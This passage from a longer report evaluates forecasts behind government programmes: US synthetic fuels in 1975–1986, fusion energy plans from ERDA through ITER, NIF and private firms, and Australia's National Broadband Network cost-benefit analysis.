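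The analysts also calculated how cautious the country would have to be to want such a policy. They used risk tolerance, which is roughly the largest stake someone would put on an even chance of doubling it or losing half of it. They estimated the nation's risk tolerance at $300–600 billion, a quarter to a half of its annual output. The smallest programme beat no programme only if risk tolerance was below $67 billion.

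Storing oil was better insurance than making synthetic fuels. A reserve of 0.6–1.0 billion barrels could replace imports for about five months. The task force expected it to bring a net benefit of $7–11 billion, with the figure varying between parts of its report. Congress authorised an oil reserve in December 1975.

The task force did not count some benefits, including a stronger American position in negotiations and lower oil prices for other importing countries. Anyone who valued these at more than $1.65 billion could reasonably have supported the smallest programme, but supporting the largest meant valuing them at more than $11 billion, which would have been harder to justify.

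### From Ford's goal to Carter's law

The task force recommended a programme anyway, starting with 350,000 barrels a day and expanding to Ford's goal of 1 million by 1985. The first phase was a weak checkpoint, because plants take years to build and the government would have had to order the second batch before learning much from the first.

The White House's *Presidential Handwriting, 10/29/1975* (1975), a file of papers that went to Ford that October, includes the summary that officials prepared for him and Congress. On its costs and benefits page, they wrote that nobody could know whether the programme would be cost-effective, and that its benefits could exceed its costs by $15 billion if oil prices kept rising, the plants were efficient and a major industry grew out of them. By their own figures, even the larger programme had only about a 10% chance of doing that well. The expected loss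 appeared on the next page, in an answer to a question. They also wrote that synthetic fuel should become cheaper than oil and gas in the early 1990s, and that the country would need about 5 million barrels of it a day by 1995. They gave no probabilities for these forecasts, which fit badly with the decision analysis. The budget director, James Lynn, reminded Ford that the main risk was that imported oil might be cheaper than synthetic fuel in ten years, and concluded that the government had to guarantee the price.

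Ford wanted more than the task force had proposed. In September 1975 he had asked Congress for an Energy Independence Authority, which would have put $100 billion into energy projects, including synthetic fuels. Breetz (2013), in *Fueled by Crisis*, traces the idea to the staff of his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller. Ford went ahead against the advice of his economists. One of them, Alan Greenspan, called the proposal "inappropriate" and thought its main virtue was its political appeal. By then the sense of crisis had faded, and Congress never passed the proposal.

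The second oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979, revived the idea of a synthetic fuels programme. Early that year a House committee proposed to spend $2 billion on synthetic fuels. The full House raised this to $3 billion, and a Senate committee considered $5 billion. In July President Jimmy Carter proposed $88 billion. Breetz calls this process "bidding up", in which politicians in a crisis compete to look bold by proposing larger sums. The staff who drafted such plans were often new to energy, and Carter's plan was written in a hurry. Breetz found that no lobby had asked for a programme on this scale. Oil companies and environmental groups both opposed it.

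The Energy Security Act of 1980 created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that could support private plants with loan guarantees, promises to buy their fuel, or price guarantees, under which the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. The law set targets of at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It allowed spending of up to $88 billion, with about $20 billion in the first instalment. In 1986, Hans Landsberg, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, wrote in its magazine *Resources* that the $88 billion came from "back-of-the-envelope calculations" of what a new tax on oil companies might raise.

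The 1992 target was higher than the largest programme the task force had studied, the one it expected to lose the most. Even the 1987 target needed ten plants of 50,000 barrels a day. According to Landsberg, nobody had yet built such a plant, and each would have cost $3.5–4.5 billion, covered about a square mile and used some 7 million tons of coal a year.

### The objections of 1979

A supporter of the law could answer that the task force's odds were out of date. In 1980 American refiners paid about $34 for a barrel of imported oil, or $22 in 1975 dollars, more than the $19 that the task force had treated as expensive. On the task force's model, the programmes of 350,000 and 1 million barrels a day would be worth $2.7 billion and $6.5 billion, but only if OPEC was certain to stay strong for the rest of the century and the plants cost what the task force had assumed.

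There was good evidence in 1979 that synthetic fuel plants would not be profitable. Majd (1979), in *A Financial Analysis of Selected Synthetic Fuel Technologies*, calculated the profits from five ways of making synthetic oil under five oil price paths. He concluded that none was viable unless oil prices rose dramatically within five or six years and the government stopped controlling domestic prices. He also treated the engineers' cost estimates as minimums, because estimates made before anyone has built a commercial plant are nearly always too low. RAND, a research organisation, later measured this pattern in first-of-a-kind plants. If costs ran 40% over the estimates, none of the five could earn a return of more than 10%, even on the highest price path.

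In *Synthetic Fuels* (1979), Joskow and Pindyck, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on Majd's work to argue against any subsidies. They estimated that synthetic fuel cost about twice as much as conventional fuel. They also asked why, if the technologies were good bets, the companies that knew most about them needed taxpayers to carry the risk. Supporters replied that the plants were too big and too risky for private firms. But the same firms had raised similar sums for the Alaskan pipeline and for oil refineries, and government backing moves risk to taxpayers without reducing it.

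Joskow and Pindyck thought that the government had caused most of the problem. Its price controls held American oil and gas below the world price, so Americans used more and companies produced less. They attributed 4–6 million of the 8–9 million barrels imported each day to these policies. Controls also discouraged investors in synthetic fuel, because there was no limit on what they could lose if oil became cheap, but they expected the government to cap their profits if it became expensive. Joskow and Pindyck recommended ending the controls and promising not to bring them back.

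They proposed that, if Congress refused, the government should guarantee a price for broad classes of fuel and let companies choose the technology. The 1980 law put price guarantees and purchase agreements among the first forms of support to try, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation awarded them to individual projects that its staff picked.

Joskow and Pindyck's case against subsidies held up well in one respect. President Reagan ended the remaining controls on oil prices in January 1981, which removed the main obstacle they had identified for oil. Companies still left the business as soon as oil prices began to fall. The controls had made it hard to see that the plants were uneconomic.

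### Falling prices and cancelled plants

| Year | Price refiners paid for imported oil | In 1975 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $37 | About $22 |
| 1985 | $27 | About $14 |
| 1986 | $14 | About $7 |

High prices had led drivers and factories to use less oil and had encouraged drilling outside OPEC. Saudi Arabia had cut its own output to hold the price up, but gave up in late 1985. In 1975 dollars, the price stayed below $10 a barrel throughout the 1990s.

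The synthetic fuel projects began to fail well before the collapse. In the spring of 1982 Exxon pulled out of Colony, a shale plant in Colorado that was to produce 45,000 barrels a day. Landsberg and Michael Coda reported in *Resources* (1983) that the plant's estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion and that its oil would have cost about $100 a barrel. Ashland abandoned a plant in Kentucky that was to make 25,000 barrels a day from coal, and another company left a similar project in Wyoming. No proposal from the Corporation's first round of applications survived past December 1982.

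The Corporation was also badly run. Its board had no quorum until October 1981, and it could not decide whether to aim for output or for a variety of technologies. Landsberg complained that its managers behaved like investment bankers, judging applicants' creditworthiness when they should have been managing innovation. By February 1983 the Corporation had $14.9 billion to spend, and more than 90 groups had applied for support. In *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a briefing for Congress updated that month, Rothberg (1981) thought that producing 30,000–60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6–12% of the target, would be a major achievement.

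Four plants got further than the rest:

- Great Plains, in North Dakota, turned coal into gas equivalent to 22,000 barrels of oil a day. It worked, and began commercial production in late 1984. But its gas was too expensive to sell without more aid, so its owners walked away in 1985 and left the Department of Energy with the plant and a $1.5 billion loan that it had guaranteed. The department sold the plant in 1988 to a cooperative of electricity companies, which kept it running.
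- Cool Water, in California, turned coal into gas and burned it to generate electricity. It started in the spring of 1984 and ran well, with a price guarantee of $120 million, a little under half of what it cost to build.
- Unocal's shale plant in Colorado had a $400 million price guarantee, at $42.50 a barrel. It was meant to produce 10,000 barrels a day, but in early 1986 technical faults were still holding it back.
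- Dow's coal gas plant in Louisiana had a price guarantee of $620 million and was due to open in 1987.

In 1984 Congress cut the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half. *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, published in April 1985 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, reported a widespread view that the Corporation had no mission left. In December 1985 Reagan signed a bill that abolished the Corporation from April 1986, although under the 1980 law it was to last until at least September 1992.

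The losses were much smaller than $88 billion. A price guarantee costs the government nothing until the plant produces fuel, so plants that failed early cost little, and the biggest loss came from the loan guarantee at Great Plains. Landsberg and Coda thought the Corporation's slow start may have been lucky. If it had moved fast, the government would have had several huge plants to rescue when the oil price fell. A rough calculation supports their view. Refiners paid about $18 a barrel for imported oil in 1987. Meeting the country's target that year with fuel at Unocal's guaranteed price of $42.50 would have cost about $4.5 billion more than importing the same amount of oil.

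### Whether the forecast was wrong

The task force forecast oil prices well. It expected $15 a barrel in 1985 if OPEC was strong and $8 if OPEC was weak. The price was about $14 in 1985 and fell to about $7 within a year. Only the peak of the early 1980s was outside the forecast range. One cartel's history can't test a 50% probability, but OPEC was strong for the first half of the decade and weak for the second, so it is hard to argue that the figure should have been 76%.

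The task force's cost forecast was too low. Unocal's $42.50 was about $25 in 1975 dollars, slightly above the task force's expensive case. The Colony estimate, if in 1982 prices, was equivalent to about $55. The error does not weaken the task force's conclusion, because correcting it would have made every programme look worse.

Independent experts were also sceptical. According to *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, a Resources for the Future study of the late 1970s concluded that the world had enough oil and gas for at least another decade "at cost levels not much higher than current prices". This forecast looked badly wrong in 1980 but about right by 1986.

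The 1980 law was based on a forecast that oil prices would keep rising. Landsberg and Coda described the companies' plans as resting on a steady rise, and the production targets made sense only on that assumption. The forecast was wrong, and the programme counts mainly as a forecasting failure, because plants delivered on time and to budget would still have sold their fuel at a loss. Poor management and the loss of political support made less difference. Congress had a better forecast on file, and officials had included the expected loss in the summary they sent to President Ford. But a careful estimate of the odds was of no use to Congress or the president in 1979, when they were competing to set the highest target.

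### Learning as the goal

Landsberg thought the programme's main goal should have been to gather information, and that the production targets "merely distorted the effort". In 1983 he and Coda described a programme that would do this. It would cover a good number of technologies, with plants large enough to reveal engineering, health and safety problems but too small to add much to the country's fuel supply. Opponents had said that such a programme would fail to impress OPEC, but Landsberg and Coda pointed out that the actual programme could hardly have impressed OPEC either.

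The 1975 analysis did not test a programme smaller than the task force's "information program", which would have produced 350,000 barrels a day, about as much as 16 plants the size of Great Plains. That programme had an expected loss even after the value of learning was included. But the expected loss per barrel of daily capacity was lower for smaller programmes, at about $6,500 for the largest, $5,400 for the medium one and $4,700 for the smallest, so a still smaller one might have come close to breaking even.

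Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. In the task force's model, companies facing high costs and no programme would build nothing in the 1990s, whether OPEC was strong or weak, so learning that synthetic fuel was expensive would not have changed their plans. The government, however, was about to pay for ten plants and then forty. It could have learned from one shale plant and one or two coal plants that the fuel cost far more than oil, and that information would have been very valuable. It eventually learned much the same from Colony, Unocal and Great Plains, but only after it had promised 2 million barrels a day.

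Landsberg nevertheless opposed abolishing the Corporation. He feared that its failure had tarnished the whole idea of synthetic fuel, and he expected coal conversion to become competitive once oil prices rose again. *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (Diaz Anadon and Nemet, 2013) is a case study of the same worry, and its subtitle refers to "the long-term consequences of perceived failures". Adjusted for inflation, the price of oil returned to its 1981 level in 2008. But American companies responded by fracturing rock to release ordinary crude, and none built a large plant to make liquid fuel from coal.

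## Fusion energy programmes

The oil shocks of the 1970s also brought money for fusion, a much more distant prospect than synthetic fuel. Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium comes from seawater, and a power plant would have to make its own tritium from lithium. The US government has paid for fusion research since 1951, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to customers.

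### What a fusion plant has to do

*Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out what a commercial fusion plant requires. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when the fuel reaches about 100 million degrees Celsius. A plant has to hold the hot fuel together until fusion has released more energy than the heating used. The ratio of energy released to heating energy is called the gain, and a gain of 1 is breakeven. A power plant needs a much higher gain, because its lasers or heating systems waste electricity and its turbines turn only part of the heat back into electricity. It also has to run reliably and sell its power at a price customers will pay.

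Magnetic fusion uses magnetic fields to keep the hot fuel away from the walls of the machine, which is usually a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Laser fusion crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so that it burns before it can fly apart, in less than a billionth of a second. In the United States, laser fusion has mostly been part of nuclear weapons research, so the plans for power plants concentrated on magnetic fusion.

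### The American plan of 1976

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is an unusually clear example of a conditional forecast. It was produced by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran American fusion research. ERDA's planners reasoned that others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they drew up five plans, called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor that companies could copy for commercial plants.

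| Logic | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | The fastest practical | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

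Logics II, III and IV would have cost nearly the same in total, because a slower programme would spend less each year but run its laboratories for longer. The planners were in effect treating fusion as having a fixed price that the government could pay quickly or slowly. Logic V would have cost more because it would have built many more machines in parallel.

The dates also depended on results. Under Logic III, a tokamak reactor might run as early as 1995 if experiments went well, or as late as 2005 if they went badly. The planners scheduled reviews of the tokamak in 1979 and of rival designs in 1982 and 1985, and they kept several designs going in case the tokamak performed poorly. They gave no probabilities for the dates, or for fusion working at all, although the synthetic fuels task force had published probabilities only eight months earlier.

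Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists magnetic fusion funding. Converted to millions of 1978 dollars with the laboratory's own price index, that funding compares with two of the plans as follows.

| Fiscal year | Logic III | Logic II | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 332 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 328 |
| 1986 | 794 | 506 | 229 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
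| 1998 | 654 | 683 | 105 |

Spending roughly followed Logic II until 1981, then fell far behind it. Under Logic III, the reactor was due in 1998. From 1978 to 1998, the government spent about $4.6 billion, 30% of what Logic III required.

### The law of 1980

Congress had voted to speed up the programme just before its funding fell behind. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* attributed slow progress to a lack of funds rather than technical barriers. It called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. According to the Act, this would require funding to double within seven years, excluding inflation, with 25% increases in each of fiscal years 1982 and 1983.

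The Act left funding levels to annual budgets. Funding rose by 15% in 1982 and 2% in 1983. By 1987 it was slightly below its 1980 level in cash terms and 29% below after inflation. The Department of Energy, which had taken over from ERDA, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

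*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) traces how US support for fusion declined. In the early 1980s, energy became a less urgent issue and Congress worried more about the budget. The Department of Energy shut down a large experiment on the main rival to the tokamak, and by 1984 it was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1995 Congress cut the next year's fusion budget by about a third and told the department to concentrate on science.

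The condition in the 1976 forecast was not met, so nobody could test its dates. The case therefore looks like a simple withdrawal of support, and some researchers still think money was the main thing the field lacked. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, argues in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026) that a lack of funding crippled the field and drove experienced people out.

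More money would have exposed the problems sooner, but the dates would probably have slipped anyway. The government did build the first big machine in the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, and Congress expected it to demonstrate breakeven. It never did, and no other magnetic machine had done so by May 2026. The planners' cost estimates also look far too low. They allowed $800 million, or about $3 billion in 2024 prices, for an experimental reactor that would generate electricity. ITER, the nearest equivalent under construction, will cost many times as much and will not generate electricity.

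### ITER

ITER is a tokamak under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which left the project in 1998 and later rejoined. The machine should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. The agreement to build it took effect in 2007. The table combines costs from the Congressional Research Service with dates from ITER's (2024) announcement of its latest baseline, or official plan.

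| | Original projection | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | Construction finished in 2016, first experiments in 2020 | First plasma in 2025 | Research operation in 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | – | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | – | 2035 | 2039 |
| Cost | $10 billion | About $15 billion | About $20 billion |

The first row exaggerates the latest delay. "First plasma" in the 2016 baseline was a brief test at low energy, after which engineers would have spent years finishing the machine. The 2024 baseline omits this test and starts with a more complete machine and 27 months of research. Deuterium-tritium operation means the same thing in both baselines, and its planned date slipped by four years in the eight years between the two plans.

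In a presentation, Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER manager, attributed the new baseline to late deliveries of parts such as the vacuum vessel, quality faults, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Most of these are problems of execution, but by citing unrealistic plans Becoulet conceded that the schedule was a poor forecast from the start. The 2016 baseline also stayed in force for almost four years after managers had stopped believing it. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, said in 2024 that the project had made clear since October 2020 that it could not achieve first plasma in 2025, Gizmodo reported.

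Nobody can state ITER's cost precisely, because members supply much of the machine as finished parts and pay their own manufacturers. Based on the figures in the table, the cost has about doubled, close to the average overrun Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for nuclear power. But the Congressional Research Service also says the United States had contributed $2.9 billion by 2023, about 9% of the international total, which implies a total of about $32 billion. Gizmodo cites a report that the cost is four times the first estimate.

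No one can check ITER's physics forecast, a gain of 10, until after 2039, more than 30 years after the members committed to the project.

### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion tested a physics forecast more quickly. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost $3.5 billion and has 192 laser beams. Its main purpose is to check the computer simulations that the United States uses to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Its builders also aimed to reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers.

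The beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of the capsule inside, and the recoil drives the rest inward at hundreds of kilometres a second. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, fusion begins there. The helium nuclei it produces heat the surrounding fuel, so the burning spreads. Simulations predicted that the capsules would ignite, and Livermore organised a campaign to achieve this by 30 September 2012.

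The National Ignition Campaign failed, ending about a factor of ten short of ignition. In late 2011, Steven Koonin, who had started a series of official reviews, said that the best shots had produced only 20% of the predicted energy, even after the scientists had adjusted the simulations to fit earlier results, according to Physics Today.

Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised the views of outside experts that July. They praised the laser, the instruments and the quality of the capsules, and they blamed the simulations:

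- Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than the simulations predicted. The modellers had been applying corrections of up to 60% to match what they saw.
- Material from the outer layer mixed into the fuel and cooled it. This cut the output sharply once the capsule moved faster than about 300 kilometres a second, and the design needed 370.
- The capsule was squeezed unevenly, and the pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required.

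Christopher Deeney, an official at the agency that funded the work, agreed. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), he said the schedule had assumed that the simulations were a good guide. The campaign had also lost time. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* estimates that installing and testing equipment took up about half of the three years it covers. But ignition took another ten years, so an extra 18 months would hardly have been enough.

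A second panel objected to the deadline itself, writing that setting a date for a discovery was "often unrealistic", as Physics Today reported. This is a fair criticism, but the government could still have asked for a probability. Crandall did so in May 2012, when he asked each reviewer how likely ignition was by the end of the year. None thought it likely, and they were right, but several were too optimistic in expecting it within a few years.

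Officials then became more pessimistic. According to the American Institute of Physics, a government report of May 2016 stated that the question was whether, not when, NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration. NIF reached ignition in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The report had not predicted failure, and the scientists had changed the capsules in the meantime. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) credits much of the improvement to larger diamond capsules, which suffered less from mixing. The simulations had been right that a laser of about this size could ignite fuel, but wrong about which capsules would work, and therefore about the date.

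NIF has since gone further, producing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy on 7 April 2025, a gain of more than 4 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). It is still far from being a power plant. The facility stores about 330 megajoules of electrical energy for each shot, so even this record shot returned less than 3% of it. NIF also fires only one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

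### Whether fusion is always thirty years away

Fusion has a reputation for always being thirty years away. The table lists dated forecasts from Rowberg, the Congressional Research Service and a BBC article, *Fusion energy pushed back beyond 2050*.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast or target | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Atomic Energy Commission | Proof of feasibility by 1977–78 | 10–11 |
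| 1971 | Richard Post, physicist | Economic fusion power by 1990 | 19 |
| 1976 | ERDA, under Logic III | Demonstration reactor in 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant by 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical power in 2024–2034 | 40–50 |
| 1990 | Department of Energy advisers | Commercial power by 2025 | 35 |
| 2012 | European laboratories | Demonstration plant in the early 2040s | About 30 |
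| 2017 | European laboratories | Demonstration plant after 2050 | More than 33 |

The joke understates the optimism of forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s, who promised results in 10 to 22 years, and overstates that of forecasters from the 1980s on, who mostly gave longer periods. Every forecast or target in the table that has fallen due was too optimistic, except ERDA's, which depended on a condition that was not met. Bad luck therefore explains these errors no better than it explains cost overruns.

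In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was, and fitted curves to the estimates. Their curve for the first plant to supply electricity put it 19.3 years away in about 1993, 28.3 in about 2003, 27.8 in about 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They conclude that the joke is out of date and that progress is accelerating.

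In 1993 the typical author expected the first fusion plant in about 2012, in 2003 in about 2031, and in both 2013 and 2023 in about 2041. The expected date moved back 29 years between 1993 and 2013, then stayed the same for the next decade. That is more encouraging than the joke that fusion is always decades away, but the date has held steady for only one decade.

The data are also less reliable than the precise figures make them look. About a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke, including one from an author who wrote that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy. The researchers counted these as forecasts because they reasoned that anyone who repeats such a number probably believes it. The downward trend is not statistically significant when fitted with a straight line (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones), only when fitted with a curve. The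 recent publications also include the plans of fusion companies, which need to sound confident to raise money, and Takeda co-founded one of these companies.

Commercial fusion electricity was "probably still 10 years away" in 2016, according to an article in the *Journal of Fusion Energy*. That 10-year period has just ended.

### Public plans and private dates in 2026

Governments now give dates for fusion between the 2030s and the 2050s. In 2021 the US National Academies concluded that a pilot plant could run between 2035 and 2040 if the government and industry invested urgently. Princeton's laboratory aims to have a pilot plant running by 2035, and Britain plans to complete one by 2040. In its October 2025 roadmap, the US Department of Energy instead promises public facilities to help private companies expand in the 2030s.

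The funding condition is again in doubt. Congress gave the Energy Department's fusion science programme $806 million for 2026, about two-thirds of what magnetic fusion received in 1978, adjusted for inflation. About a fifth of the 2026 budget goes to ITER. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reports that President Trump proposed cutting the programme to $755 million for 2027, in the same week that another part of the department announced its largest investment in fusion.

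Private companies have become the main funders of new machines in the United States, and they give earlier dates. They raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. In an industry survey of 53 companies, over half expected to supply the grid in the early 2030s and more than three-quarters by the end of that decade (Jones 2025, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*). In the same trade association's first survey, most companies already expected to supply the grid in the 2030s (Banks 2021, *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s*). The expected date has therefore not slipped in four years, but few companies that gave a later one would find investors.

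The most prominent companies have committed themselves to specific years:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims for net fusion energy in 2027, and then a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia.
- Helion Energy has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.
- Pacific Fusion plans a demonstration by 2030 that releases more energy than the whole facility uses, and commercial plants by the mid-2030s.

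None of these dates had arrived by late 2026, so nobody can yet call them wrong, but the companies had shown little to make them likely. In May 2026 Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion energy institute, told Gizmodo that no other facility had come close to NIF on energy gain. She has an interest in saying so, but published measurements support her. Physicists judge a machine by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), the product for a 2022 experiment on FuZE, a machine associated with the company Zap Energy, is about one ten-thousandth of NIF's in 2020, two years before ignition. The comparison is rough, because laser fusion needs a higher product than other approaches, and the companies' newer machines should do better.

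The purchase agreements are also limited evidence that commercial fusion will work, because Google has agreed to buy power from Commonwealth only if the plant produces any, much as airlines once reserved delivery positions for Concorde. Besides achieving energy gain, a commercial plant will have to breed its own tritium on a scale that nobody has demonstrated, and its walls will have to survive years of radiation, neither of which NIF has tested.

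## Public broadband networks

Broadband technology already works, whereas nobody knew whether fusion would work when governments began to pay for it. The important forecasts for broadband are therefore about how much speed people will want, what each connection will cost, how many homes will subscribe, and whether a rival will serve them first. Streaming a high-definition film takes about 5 megabits per second (Mbps), and people sharing a connection need enough speed for everything they do at once.

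### The choice of technology

A government can pay for several kinds of connection:

- Fibre to the home is a glass cable all the way to the building. It costs the most to install, but the owner can later make it faster by changing the equipment at each end.
- Fibre to the node runs to a street cabinet, and the old copper telephone wire covers the rest. It is cheaper and quicker to build, but the signal weakens along the copper.
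- Cable networks, built for television, can carry fast broadband, but only where a company has already laid them.
- Fixed wireless sends a radio signal from a mast to an antenna on the house. It suits scattered homes, which share the mast's capacity.
- Satellites reach almost anywhere. Older ones orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, which causes a noticeable delay. Low-orbit satellites fly a few hundred kilometres up and avoid the delay, but the operator needs thousands of them, and customers in the same area share capacity.

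Fibre is worth its extra cost only if enough people will soon pay for speeds that copper can't deliver. Take-up matters because most of the cost comes from running the network past every home, whether or not anyone inside subscribes. If that costs $2,000 a home and 40% of homes subscribe, the cost per customer is $5,000. If a rival takes half of those customers, it rises to $10,000.

### Australia's two plans

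In April 2009 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a National Broadband Network that would cost up to A$43 billion. A new public company, NBN Co, would take eight years to lay fibre to 90% of homes, schools and workplaces, at speeds of up to 100 Mbps. Wireless and satellite would serve the rest. The government committed to the project without a cost-benefit analysis, and NBN Co soon fell far behind schedule.

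The conservative Coalition won the September 2013 election after promising a cheaper network. It kept the fibre that NBN Co had laid but used copper and cable for most of the remaining homes, an approach called the multi-technology mix.

| | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre plan, cost | Up to A$43 billion (2009), A$73 billion (December 2013) | Never tested |
| Fibre plan, coverage | 90% of premises in eight years | The new government changed the plan after four |
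| Mixed plan, cost | A$29.5 billion (2013 election), A$41 billion (December 2013) | About A$51 billion |
| Mixed plan, speed | At least 25 Mbps for everyone by the end of 2016 | The government declared the network complete in December 2020 |

The A$73 billion estimate is weak evidence that the fibre plan would have overrun by 70%. NBN Co produced it for new ministers who had campaigned against the plan, and it does not cover quite the same costs as the figure it is compared with.

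### The forecast of 15 megabits per second

The Coalition then appointed a panel under Michael Vertigan, a former senior official, to compare the options. For the panel's *Independent cost-benefit analysis of broadband and review of regulation* (2014), the consultancy Communications Chambers estimated how much speed households would need. It divided internet use into 13 kinds of application and estimated how much speed and time each would take. It assumed that half of all use would fall in the busiest four hours of the day, then calculated how often uses would overlap. For example, if one application runs 50% of the time and another 40%, they run together 20% of the time. The consultants did this for 192 kinds of household and left out the four busiest minutes of each month.

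The median household was forecast to need 15 Mbps in 2023, the top 5% at least 43 Mbps, and the top 0.01% 48 Mbps.

The forecast drew immediate criticism. In the 2014 Conversation article *Broadband projections fail reality test*, the engineer Rod Tucker compared the forecast with the rising trend in average measured speeds and called it "simply wrong". Robert Kenny, a co-founder of Communications Chambers, replied that nobody should build a network for the median user, because it would disappoint half the customers. A network built for 95% of users would need 43 Mbps, at a time when the average Australian line ran at 16 Mbps.

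The disagreement was partly about method. A European study that the panel cited forecast a need for 165 Mbps in 2020 by assuming that required speed would grow in proportion to traffic. The panel objected that a household watching twice as many films, one after another, doubles its traffic without needing a faster connection.

Later traffic figures support the panel on this point. Andrew Leigh, a minister in the present Labor government, said in *Doorstop Press Conference* (2026) that a typical Canberra household uses more than 500 gigabytes a month. If half of that falls in the four busiest hours of each day, as the consultants assumed, the household averages only about 4.6 Mbps in those hours. Its peaks are higher, but such a low average makes a median need of about 15 Mbps believable.

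The forecast for the heaviest users was much worse. It put the top 5% and the top 0.01% of households only 5 Mbps apart, which is an implausibly narrow range. The model allowed an hour for downloading a console game, and less in later years. Large games had reached 100 gigabytes by 2023, and downloading one in an hour takes about 220 Mbps. The error may not have mattered much, because a household can leave the download running overnight.

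Official forecasters later reached similar results. According to Lightning Broadband's *Fixed Line Broadband Bandwidth And Data Demand Forecast*, the government's communications research bureau estimated that 95% of households needed 24 Mbps or less in 2018 and would need 56 Mbps or less in 2028. At a constant growth rate, the 2023 figure would be about 37 Mbps, below the panel's 43. The bureau used much the same method, however, so it could easily have made the same mistakes.

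### Whether to build with copper first

The panel's main results came from a survey of what households would pay for faster connections, although the 15 Mbps figure attracted more attention. An extra megabit per second was worth A$1.50 a month to people with very slow connections, 70 cents to those at 50 Mbps and nothing to those at 90 Mbps. The table gives the results in billions of Australian dollars, in present value, compared with building nothing more.

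| | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and cable upgrades without subsidy | 17.6 | 24.0 |
| Multi-technology mix | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Fibre to the home | 35.3 | 1.8 |

The panel thus rated the mix A$16.1 billion better than fibre. Fibre's extra cost made up about A$10.4 billion of the gap, and the rest came mainly from customers having to wait longer for it. But the mix was still A$6.1 billion worse than leaving the job to the market, mainly because of wireless and satellite service for remote homes. That service cost A$4.8 billion and brought A$0.6 billion in benefits, a loss of almost A$7,000 for each additional customer.

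The panel varied its assumptions in many simulations, and the mix beat fibre in 98% of them. The panel chose the ranges for those assumptions, and the simulations could not allow for errors outside them, so the result does not mean the mix had a 98% chance of being the better choice.

The panel calculated that fibre would win only if willingness to pay for speeds beyond the reach of copper grew by more than 13% a year for ten years and nobody upgraded the copper later. It thought such growth unlikely. *Assessing the benefits of high-speed broadband* reports a new survey from 2022, which found that willingness to pay had grown by 8.8% a year for download speed and 11.5% for upload speed, after inflation. Smaller and poorer households were reluctant to pay extra for much more than 50 Mbps. Despite the fast growth in willingness to pay, the benefits of the network were still well below the 2014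 forecast. The survey supports the panel's view that few households would pay for very high speeds, and suggests that the panel still overestimated the benefits.

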